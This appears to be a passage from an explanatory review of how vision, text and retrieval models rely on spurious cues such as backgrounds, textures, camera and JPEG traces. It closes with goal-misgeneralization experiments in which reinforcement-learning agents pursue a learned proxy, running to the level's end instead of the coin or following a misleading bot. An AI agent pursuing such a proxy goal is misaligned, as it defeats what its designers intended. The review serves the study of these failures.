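To check whether the system was relying on green backgrounds, Westerveld and de Vries searched separately with the horse part and the grass part of one horse photograph. If the system had recognised horses, the horse part should have worked and the grass part should have failed. From the top five results for each, they concluded that the system was identifying the green background instead of the horses. Photographers had often taken all the pictures in a theme in one or a few places, so the right background usually led to the right theme. They warned that anyone who tested only on Corel might believe that a system could find horses, tropical fish and pub signs when it had learned to find grass with yellow flowers, dark sea and clear blue sky.

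This is better evidence than a strong baseline would be, because it shows what one system responded to. But Westerveld and de Vries published it as an illustration, with one photograph and ten results, and did not score it. They could have divided every horse picture and reported one MAP for the horses alone and another for the grass alone. If the grass had scored close to 0.31 and the horses close to 0.03, there would be little doubt that the system found horse pictures mainly by their grass. They gave no divided queries for fish or pub signs.

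Westerveld and de Vries's collection also contained images that could help separate the effect of the object from that of the background without any cutting. The Thailand theme included pictures of elephants, which counted as errors in a search for elephants. Westerveld and de Vries expected the system's score to fall rather than rise if these pictures were counted as correct, because their backgrounds were different and the system would probably miss them. They did not test this prediction.

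### Pavlidis's graded pictures

A divided query shows which part of a picture a system uses, but not how far it can cope with change. In *A Set of Images for Testing CBIR Techniques* (2008), Pavlidis proposed eleven pictures, most of them of dogs, with different degrees of similarity. The easiest comparison used the brightened dog photograph described earlier, which a system should rate as closer to the original than to a landscape with similar colours. The comparisons then became harder:

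| Pictures compared | What a failure would expose |
|---|---|
| A dog, a brighter copy, and a landscape with similar colours | Reliance on overall colour |
| The same dog in a new pose and place, and the new place without the dog | Reliance on the background |
| The dog with and without bars in front of it | Inability to ignore an obstruction |

The second comparison resembles the horse-and-grass test, except that the empty background is a separate photograph. A system that matches dogs should pair the two dog pictures, while one that matches backgrounds should pair one of them with the empty scene.

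Pavlidis reported results for two methods. One reduced each picture to three numbers describing how brightness varied within small squares. The other, run by Jung-Eun Lee at Michigan State University, matched distinctive local points. Both passed the easy comparison and failed the harder ones. The three-number method still looked good in a search starting from the first dog picture. The three nearest results were the brighter copy, a larger version of the same photograph, and a picture of two dogs. The method's failures became obvious only when Pavlidis listed the distances between all 55 pairs.

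Passing a test with eleven pictures is not enough to show that a method works. A program that assigned distances at random would satisfy any one of these comparisons half the time. Pavlidis similarly warned in *The Holy Grail of Multimedia Information Retrieval* (2008) that a linear classifier with three features has an even chance of separating eight randomly labeled pictures. A convincing test would repeat the same steps with many other objects, as Pavlidis suggested.

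### Swapping the background

Researchers later built such tests on a much larger scale by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them into other scenes. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, and then onto one from a random class. The difference in accuracy is the background gap:

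background gap = accuracy(same-class background) − accuracy(random background).

A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of those with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% of those with random backgrounds. The difference between the last two figures, 6.0 points, is its background gap. Accuracy fell 19.9 points between the originals and the random backgrounds, but 13.9 of those points were lost even when the new background suited the object, so that part of the drop probably came mostly from the cutting and pasting. Networks trained only on the nine classes had larger background gaps, of 13 to 22 points. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because it allows a search through many backgrounds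 for each object.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between matching and random backgrounds with a scale, much as Pavlidis had graded the dog pictures. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs and pasted other objects into a selection of the empty scenes, which gave about 954,000 pictures. The distance between object and scene was the distance between the new object's class and the class of the object that had been there before. To measure it, they compared the vectors that ten trained classifiers use to represent each class:

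distance(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ).

Here uᵢ is a classifier's vector for class i, and the researchers averaged the rescaled distances over the ten classifiers. Another bird is therefore a small mismatch in a scene that used to contain a hen. Accuracy fell for all 35 models between the smallest and largest mismatches, by about 9 to 19 percentage points. Given the empty scenes, six representative models correctly identified the missing object from 1,000 classes 13.3% of the time on average.

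In a minority of scenes, more often those with human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance instead of falling, and the researchers could not explain why. The curve also had a different shape when they took distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The predictor of the errors is therefore distance as image classifiers represent it, which is not quite the same as distance in meaning.

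Bersch and colleagues also examined the internals of a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as small patches and combines them into one summary. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. The correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, so the network had detected the object but based its answer on something else. Most of the extra errors at large distances were different, because few patches detected the object at all. These errors look more like an inability to recognize the object than a preference for the background.

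### Background in the vectors used for search

Many current search systems compare vectors from encoders such as CLIP. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested whether an image's vector is roughly the sum of a vector for its object and a vector for its background. They made 300,000 composite pictures and measured the cosine similarity between each composite's vector and the sum of the vectors for its two parts. A value of 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. Among models with similar network designs, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 (a newer encoder of the same type as CLIP), 0.82 for CLIP, and 0.72 for a classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

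If the sum is a good approximation, a search works much like the one Westerveld and de Vries took apart. Let a and c be the vectors for two objects, and b and d those for their backgrounds. Apart from scaling, the similarity of the two scenes is

(a + b) · (c + d) = a·c + a·d + b·c + b·d.

The last term is large when the backgrounds match, whatever the objects are. Some caution is necessary because the vectors these encoders give natural pictures all point in broadly similar directions, which alone would raise the measured similarity. But the encoders also made the expected errors. Without further training, CLIP had an average accuracy of 74.5% on the Waterbirds pictures and only 51.3% on the worst combination of bird and background.

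Zaazou and Thomas used the same property to reduce the errors. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the resulting vectors, which largely cancelled out the differences between backgrounds. They then trained the encoder to produce this average for the object on any background. Worst-group accuracy rose above 90%, even when a classifier built on the encoder was trained only on birds in their usual surroundings.

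### Texture against shape

A tester can cut a horse away from the grass, but it is much harder to separate its shape from its coat. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and five co-authors did this with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of their pictures combines the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. If a network answers "boat", it followed the shape, and if it answers "chair", it followed the texture. The score, called shape bias, is

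shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. There were 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories. People mostly followed the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed the texture. For several years, many researchers treated this "texture bias" as an established fact about convolutional networks, the type to which ResNet-50 belongs.

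Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim of texture bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colours and parts of outlines, and that the texture filled the whole picture, including the background, so there was more of it. The human participants chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

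Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of making two cues conflict. They weakened texture by smoothing away fine detail, and shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of the same 800 photographs.

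| Share of normal accuracy that remained | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, newer training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| 3 by 3 shuffle | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| 6 by 6 shuffle | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, by their own measurements, the treatments were not equally strong. Smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy under the shuffle simply because the shuffle removed more. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, since both saw the same pictures.

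Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the shape-bias formula does not show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that matches the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. When standard convolutional networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. In about three-quarters of cases they gave some other answer, which the formula ignores. Kim and colleagues built a new set that shows each cue more clearly, using ten categories with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture. A ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new ones.

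These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the tests measure different things. A network that can identify nearly every animal from either its shape or its texture would hardly be affected by smoothing the texture, and it would do equally well on both halves of the new set. It might still follow the texture every time the two disagreed. The criticisms show that the 2019 pictures were poor examples, but testers still need pictures in which shape and texture conflict, because only those can show which cue a network follows. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for satellite and aerial pictures depended more on texture and those for medical pictures more on colour, so no single answer is likely to hold for every kind of picture.

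### Asking vision-language models about unexpected objects

To test a vision-language model, a tester can change the object named in the question instead of editing the picture. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) did this with 50 questions about whether an object was present. They replaced objects that were present with others in the picture that fitted the scene less well, and absent objects with other absent ones that fitted it better. For a picture of a baseball field, a question about a baseball bat became one about a vehicle that was also there. For a country scene with a cow, a question about a truck became one about a sheep, and neither was there. Four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of between 96 and 100 on the original questions. Their scores on the new questions were between 58 and 61, not far above the 50 or so that guessing would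 give.

Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty cannot explain this drop, because the pictures were identical. But the questions were about different objects, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be small or partly hidden. A cow can also be mistaken for a sheep because they look alike. In their larger benchmark of 2,000 questions, they deliberately chose unexpected objects that took up less of the picture, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of surprise. The best models scored about 79 on that benchmark.

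Replacing the object in the picture avoids this problem, because the scene and the question stay the same. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports such a test, in which an image generator swapped the object the question asked about for another, so the correct answer was always no. Six models still answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time. Larger models did not always do better. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 4 billion parameters, answered yes in 27% of cases, while the one with 32 billion did so in 35%.

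Other tests from 2026 resemble the divided horse photograph more closely. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes splitting a picture into an object-only version and a background-only version, then using both to train models to ignore the background. If a model detects a dog in the background-only version, the background is a likely reason. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs original and edited pictures and tests models with questions about each alone and both together. If a model is right about the original but wrong about the edited version, even its correct answer may have been based on what it had learned to expect.

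### Whether the editing causes the errors

In all the tests that alter pictures, a network might fail only because of the editing. A pasted horse, for example, may have a hard outline or stand in the wrong light. Researchers usually control for this by editing the comparison pictures in the same way, as Xiao and colleagues did with their same-class backgrounds.

Bersch and colleagues had pasted every object, so they had to check whether the pasting got worse as the mismatch grew. None of the 18 properties they measured, such as the object's size and position, had a correlation with distance above 0.03. After they adjusted for these properties and for the difficulty of each scene and cut-out, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, but it remained in all 35 models. Adjusting for edge sharpness as well made almost no difference. They could not fully rule out that some objects and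 scenes clash visually for reasons unrelated to meaning.

Removing the object to test the background alone can leave clues to what was there. If a tester covers the object with a black box, the size of the box is a clue. Filling the object's area with a generative network may be worse, because the network could have learned to put an insect on a flower. Xiao and colleagues therefore filled it with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. Bersch and colleagues used a generative network, but a person inspected each result.

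Edited pictures are also hard to produce when they depict something unusual. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted 120 of 135 pictures with a changed colour, but only 110 of 302 with a changed number of things. Image generators seem to favour familiar arrangements, so they may be least able to draw the pictures that would best test a model's expectations. The researchers also had the generator redraw the ordinary pictures so that their style would match that of the edited ones.

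Westerveld and de Vries had none of these problems because they could leave part of the query out of the sum. A modern network usually needs a complete image as input.

### When the background is good evidence

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue that using the background is not always a fault. Seeing who is with a dog may help to recognise that particular dog. A natural setting can identify a spectacled bear whose face is partly hidden, but snow can make a cheetah look like a snow leopard. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, notes that people also use the surroundings to identify partly hidden objects. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly.

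Suppose a viewer must decide whether an animal is a horse or a camel, and treats the scene and the animal's outline as independent clues. If the scene favours a horse by 9 to 1 and a blurred outline favours a camel by 2 to 1, the combined odds favour a horse by 4.5 to 1, so the viewer should say "horse". If the outline is clear and favours a camel by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds favour a camel by about 111 to 1, and a viewer who still says "horse" is giving the scene too much weight.

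Removing the influence of the background can also reduce performance on ordinary pictures. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher on pictures with random backgrounds, but lower on unedited ones. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that the scene helped vision-language models identify objects that belonged in it, but distracted them from objects that did not.

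### Cues that nobody thought to separate

Searching with the horse and the grass separately shows only how each of them affects the results. It would not have led anyone to suspect another proxy, which Westerveld and de Vries found by accident while trying different settings. When they described each picture by a single cluster, adding the positions of the blocks consistently improved the results. A single cluster always sits in the middle of the picture, so its position data could indicate little more than whether the picture was upright or wide. That helped because pictures in the same theme tended to have the same orientation.

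In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that highlight the parts of the input behind an answer can reveal when a model relies on a shortcut. They trained two models of the same design to answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid. One had to work out the shapes' relative positions, and the other could rely on a shortcut. Widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish between the two.

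A more promising approach is to start from a model's mistakes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They asked the same model which errors might come from a misleading cue. For example, a person carrying an umbrella in sunshine might lead a model to say that it was raining. People checked GPT-4o's suggestions and kept 194. For each one, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, then kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue.

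On the original pictures for these cases, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The scores are low partly because every question was one that GPT-4o had got wrong. The generated pictures are a fairer test. On those with the cue, the best model scored 51%, while the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. Each group had only ten pictures, so a difference of 30 points is three pictures, and a few of the 124 cues may be due to chance. Training one model on such pictures raised its accuracy on cues it had not been trained on from 35% to 78%, but lowered its general performance by about 14%.

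This procedure finds cues that no one had listed beforehand, but only if they have already caused an error in the original questions.

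## Cues people overlook: cameras, scanners and compression

A cue can also determine a search's results without causing any errors that would help someone find it. In *How to Visually Retrieve Images from the St. Andrews Collection Using GIFT*, Müller and Geissbühler describe such a case from ImageCLEF 2004, which again used the roughly 28,000 St Andrews photographs. They gave their program, GIFT, each query's example picture but not its written description. GIFT compared colour histograms, the most common colour in each region, and Gabor filter responses.

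### The queen at the parade

One example picture showed the queen at a military parade. GIFT returned the same picture and a few others of the queen, apparently at the same event. Müller and Geissbühler attributed the matches to similar grey levels and especially to the frame around each image, though a user would probably have been pleased with the results. The photographs most likely came from the same camera and scanner.

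The results were correct, but that isn't evidence that the program found them for the right reason. A photographer at a parade takes several pictures with one camera, and an archive probably scans them together. A program that matches scanner tone will then return the same pictures as one that recognises the queen. Testing with a picture of the queen from another archive, or a picture of a fishing boat from the same camera and scanner, would distinguish the two programs. Müller and Geissbühler did not report such a test. Their explanation is based on knowing what GIFT measured, and they could have checked part of it by cropping out the frames and searching again.

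Shared origins helped with only some queries. GIFT's mean average precision was 0.0919, while the best system, Daedalus, scored 0.5865 using mostly text. One query was for portraits of church ministers by the photographer Thomas Rodger, and a picture alone seldom shows the sitter's profession or who took it. *Dublin City University at CLEF 2004* reports that adding image matching to a text search on the same collection improved results only slightly.

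Müller and Geissbühler also submitted a version of GIFT that distinguished 16 grey levels instead of four. They expected it to do better on pictures that were mostly grey and brown, but it scored 0.0625. They had also changed the colour and texture settings, so it is hard to tell how much the grey levels affected the result. For future work, they suggested giving all the pictures a standard range of greys, turning brown tones into grey and removing backgrounds. They also wanted three to five example pictures per query, so that a program could look for what the examples had in common. That would help only if the examples came from more than one scanner.

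### Reading the camera from a vector

People can see a frame or a brown tint if they look, but most traces of modern cameras and image files are much harder to see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 47 vision encoders register them anyway. Some were trained on labelled pictures and some, including CLIP, on captioned pictures. Others were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels, for instance by matching altered versions of the same picture.

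The researchers began with JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. They saved each picture with one of six settings, chosen at random, and computed its vector with an encoder that they kept fixed. They then trained a linear classifier, which calculates weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, to predict the setting, and tested it on new pictures. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but with vectors from encoders trained on captions, accuracy could exceed 80%. Because the settings were random, the classifier could not have predicted them from the subject of the picture.

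Researchers can't randomly assign cameras to existing photographs, and people use different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier could infer the camera from the subject. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with records of the camera and its settings, and covered the central 95% of each so that encoders could no longer identify objects. They also used different photographers for training and testing. The classifier, using only the remaining border, picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time for every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance. It did better on uncovered pictures, which suggests that cameras and subjects are correlated.

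### Information that is present and information that matters

Information that can be decoded from a network does not necessarily affect its output. Suppose one number in an image's vector is 0.00 for one JPEG setting and 0.01 for another, while the numbers that depend on the subject differ by 5 or more. A classifier can multiply the small number by 1,000 and identify the setting every time, but a difference of 0.01 will hardly affect a search program that compares whole vectors. Failing to decode the setting also doesn't prove that the vector lacks this information, because a linear classifier can miss information held in a more complicated form.

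Ramos and colleagues measured how these traces affect object recognition. They labelled each test picture according to its nearest neighbours, the training pictures with the most similar vectors, and varied which training pictures had been processed in the same way as the test picture. Suppose the test picture shows a horse and was saved at JPEG quality 75. Its similarity is 0.80 to the nearest horse and 0.77 to the nearest cow, and sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.05. If only the cow picture shares the setting, its similarity rises to 0.82 and it becomes the closer match.

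| Quality of horse pictures | Quality of other pictures | Similarity to horse | Similarity to cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 75 | 95 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 95 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In the last row the cow wins, although neither animal has changed. If the encoder ignored compression, all three rows would give the same answer. The difference in accuracy between the last two arrangements therefore measures how much the processing matters:

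distraction = |accuracy when correct matches share the processing − accuracy when incorrect matches share it|.

The researchers averaged over all combinations of settings, so the measure does not depend on one setting being worse for recognition than another.

JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained on captions were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least. Interpolation, the formula that fills in pixels when a program resizes a picture, mostly made no significant difference, even though a classifier could identify the method from the best encoders' vectors with accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing.

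Both extreme arrangements are artificial, because each test picture needs its own version of the training set. When the researchers assigned the settings at random, or gave all the training pictures one setting and the test picture another, accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline. A more common robustness test, which processes all the test pictures differently from the training pictures, would have missed most of the problem because it lowers the similarity of right and wrong matches alike and so seldom changes their order.

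Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one picture as a query and had to find the other picture of the same object. All the encoders did worse when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder was nearly perfect when they came from the other type, but it ranked the right picture first less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. A shared camera probably helped GIFT find the queen, but here it led encoders to the wrong object.

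### Linking compression to class

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of this sensitivity in the training data. They measured the association between JPEG settings and object classes with Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. V was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. Both values are low, but networks trained on the larger set were consistently more sensitive to processing and cameras. The sets also differ in size, and the training procedures differed slightly, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

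A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of the 1,000 classes. They saved each training picture using its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0, compression carries no information about the class. At p = 1, the setting narrows the possible classes from 1,000 to about 45, so it is a useful shortcut but can't identify the class on its own.

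They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each value of p. At p = 0, a classifier could decode the settings from the network only about as well as chance, and less well than from a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. As p rose, both decoding and distraction increased. Accuracy on the original test pictures held up while the link was weak and fell once it was strong. But when the researchers compressed the test pictures by the same rule as the training pictures, accuracy rose with p. Someone who tested only on those pictures would have concluded that the networks were getting better at recognising objects.

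The networks also encoded resizing, camera make and aperture more strongly, although the experiment had linked only compression to the classes. Stojnić and colleagues infer that the networks had learned to rely on fine traces in the pixels in general. The JPEG setting was easy to decode after the second of five blocks of layers, both in an ordinary network and in one trained with a strong link between compression and class. In deeper blocks, it became harder to decode in the ordinary network but easier in the other.

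Captions can also link topics to camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted about 40 million web photographs with camera records into 6,238 topics by caption. Photographs of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers then assembled three training sets of 6.4 million photographs each, with associations between topic and camera settings of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association had the highest distraction scores and recognised objects least well. Decoding accuracy followed no clear pattern, so a tester relying on decoding alone could have missed the effect.

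### Reducing the sensitivity

Self-supervised training usually alters pictures heavily and at random, which might explain why these encoders were less sensitive. Stojnić and colleagues tried the same remedy in ordinary ImageNet training, randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and converting some to grey. Müller and Geissbühler similarly proposed turning brown tones into grey, but in the collection being searched rather than in the training pictures.

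Their other remedy works on a finished encoder. They added a linear layer that transforms each vector and trained it against a classifier that tried to predict the JPEG setting. They adjusted the classifier to predict better, then adjusted the layer to make it fail, and repeated this ten times. Other terms in the training kept each new vector close to the original and pushed apart the vectors of pictures with the same setting. The results for a ResNet-50 were as follows:

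| Remedy | JPEG setting decoded | Objects recognised | JPEG distraction (points) | Camera distraction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered training pictures | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The added layer cut JPEG distraction by 70%, but a classifier's accuracy at identifying the JPEG setting fell only from 37.3% to 31.2%. With both remedies, the classifier still did better than guessing, although the setting had almost stopped affecting recognition. Removing a cue's influence is therefore easier than removing every trace of it, and a tester who used only the classifier's accuracy would underestimate the improvement. The layer also reduced sensitivity to cameras, even though the researchers trained it only on JPEG settings.

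Together, the remedies lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.7 points, but they can improve accuracy on unusual ones. With altered training pictures, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on art and other renditions of objects. The added layer helped many other encoders on such tests, but it sometimes hurt those that were less sensitive to begin with. Sensitivity can also help with some tasks. Networks trained with a strong link between compression and class were better at telling generated images from real ones, a task for which fine traces in the pixels are useful evidence.

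Training without heavy image alterations does not fully explain why caption-trained encoders are sensitive. SigLIP is also trained without them, yet its vectors contain less information about JPEG settings than those of some similar encoders.

### Searching text for cues that nobody listed

Cameras and image files often record their own settings, so these researchers had a list of cues to test, but no such list exists for most proxies. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, developed a way to search for proxies in text classifiers. Their main test used the task described earlier, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

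GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the second sentence. A program runs the code on all the examples and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation. This reduced 625 proposals to ten.

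An odds ratio measures the strength of the association by dividing the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. For negation words in the second sentence, the ratio was 2.86. About 53% of the pairs with a negation word there were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs.

To test whether a trained model uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove it without changing how the two sentences relate. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the relation. The researchers then compute the average change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label:

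Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

A human reviewer who checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from another task, found that 94 had kept the correct label.

By this test, the language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns. Removing the overlap of words between the two sentences, for example, lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same task, relied on only six. One pattern combined a word like "there" or "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "contradicts" by about 7 points but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's. A tester who has a list of the spurious correlations in a data set therefore still has to check which ones a given model uses.

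Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same conclusion from the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.01), a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. Neither model passed the test for using it, but this evidence is weak because only 27 edited pairs were available. Removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing negation did. Relative to the variation between pairs, the effect on BERT was slightly larger than that of negation, which passed with 421 pairs. The result is therefore better described as inconclusive than as evidence that the models ignore the pattern.

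As a control, the researchers applied the method to film reviews. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the label, but removing them while preserving the review's sentiment changed the probability by less than one point on average. The method flagged none of the 13 patterns tested. This shows that it does not flag every strong association, although the control used only one model and one training run.

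In a data set of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed when the edits removed several of them together. Six contained words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, which are plausible proxies for toxicity. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by more than 65 points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative, so a person still has to decide whether a classifier should depend on the words the method identifies.

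UNMASK can find only cues that a short piece of code can express, so it misses cues such as topic or writing style. The edits may also change other things, and when they remove several patterns at once, Δp is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of the procedure on data for testing reward models and found associations with length, formatting and apologies. A reward model could use these cues, but they did not test any reward model on this data to see whether it does.

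### Comparing the top results with the whole collection

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for unlisted cues in image retrieval. Their method needs an encoder, a query and a set of pictures of one kind, such as televisions, but no labels. One model writes a caption for each picture, and another extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. After merging words that mean the same, the program compares how often each item e occurs in the highest-ranked pictures and in the whole set:

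Δ(e) = share of top results with e − share of all pictures with e.

If 20% of all the people in a set are smiling but 50% of those in the top results are, Δ is 0.30. The program repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the pictures and reports only items whose Δ is reliably above or below zero.

Captions are often wrong or incomplete, but these errors do not necessarily reverse the result. Let α be the probability that a caption mentions an item that is present, and β the probability that it mentions one that is absent. On average, the observed difference is (α − β) times the true one. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 0.30 would appear as 0.18, which is too small but has the right sign. This holds when α and β are the same for the top results as for the other pictures. If the captioning model detects smiles more readily in the sort of portrait that the encoder ranks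 highly, the captions could show a difference that does not exist in the pictures.

In a search for "person" on a set of faces, the encoder AIMv2 ranked pictures described as "Asian woman", "Asian man" or "smiling" higher than their share of the set would suggest. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on another set of faces to test whether such differences came from the encoders or from the pictures. Of 15 differences found with several encoders, 14 went in the same direction in both sets, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance.

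Their most direct test resembles the St Andrews search. They took photographs of televisions, converted a random half to black and white, and had CLIP rank them for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 were black and white. If the conversion had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in a million. Because the photographs to convert were chosen at random, differences between the televisions cannot explain the result.

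The researchers then removed the part of the query's vector that pointed in the direction of "black and white". If q is the query's vector and g is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new query is

q′ = q − (q · g)g.

After this change, black-and-white pictures appeared among the top results about as often as in the whole set, which confirms that the ranking had depended on the cue. A difference in frequency alone cannot establish this. For example, people who smile in photographs may also face the camera more often, so an encoder that responds only to pose would still rank smiling people highly.

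Parent and colleagues note that their method does not determine whether an association is harmful or relevant to the query. It also depends on what the captions contain. A captioning model might describe a picture frame or a brown tint, so the method could have found part of the cue behind the queen's pictures. It is unlikely to find a JPEG setting, because captions describe what people can see.

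## Testing whether an agent learned the wrong goal

An image search program returns a ranking, but an agent takes a series of actions, and a tester has to infer the goal of those actions. In the first experiments on goal misgeneralization, researchers did this much as one might test a search program for reliance on backgrounds. They trained an agent in conditions where two cues always occurred together, then separated the cues and recorded which one the agent followed.

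### Moving the coin

In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues described earlier, the agent that ran past the coin was playing CoinRun, a video game full of enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 different levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves, but in every training level the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random accessible place.

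An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicted, so they had not ignored it entirely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different type of agent and found that it earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Making the coin invisible, like searching with the grass alone, removes the intended cue and leaves everything else in place.

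These tests did not show whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. They also examined the trained system's actor, which chooses the actions, and its critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not clearly change it. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, and a tester who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

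In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers intended. If they wanted the agent to seek lines, it pursued the wrong goal, but nothing in its training favoured shape over colour.

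### Following a bad guide

Langosco and colleagues designed their training levels to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues found a case in an agent that another team had built to study learning by imitation. This agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed each episode. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a second bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

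The researchers replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its past rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. In a separate test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, whereas the agent following the misleading bot still crossed a complicated landscape skilfully.

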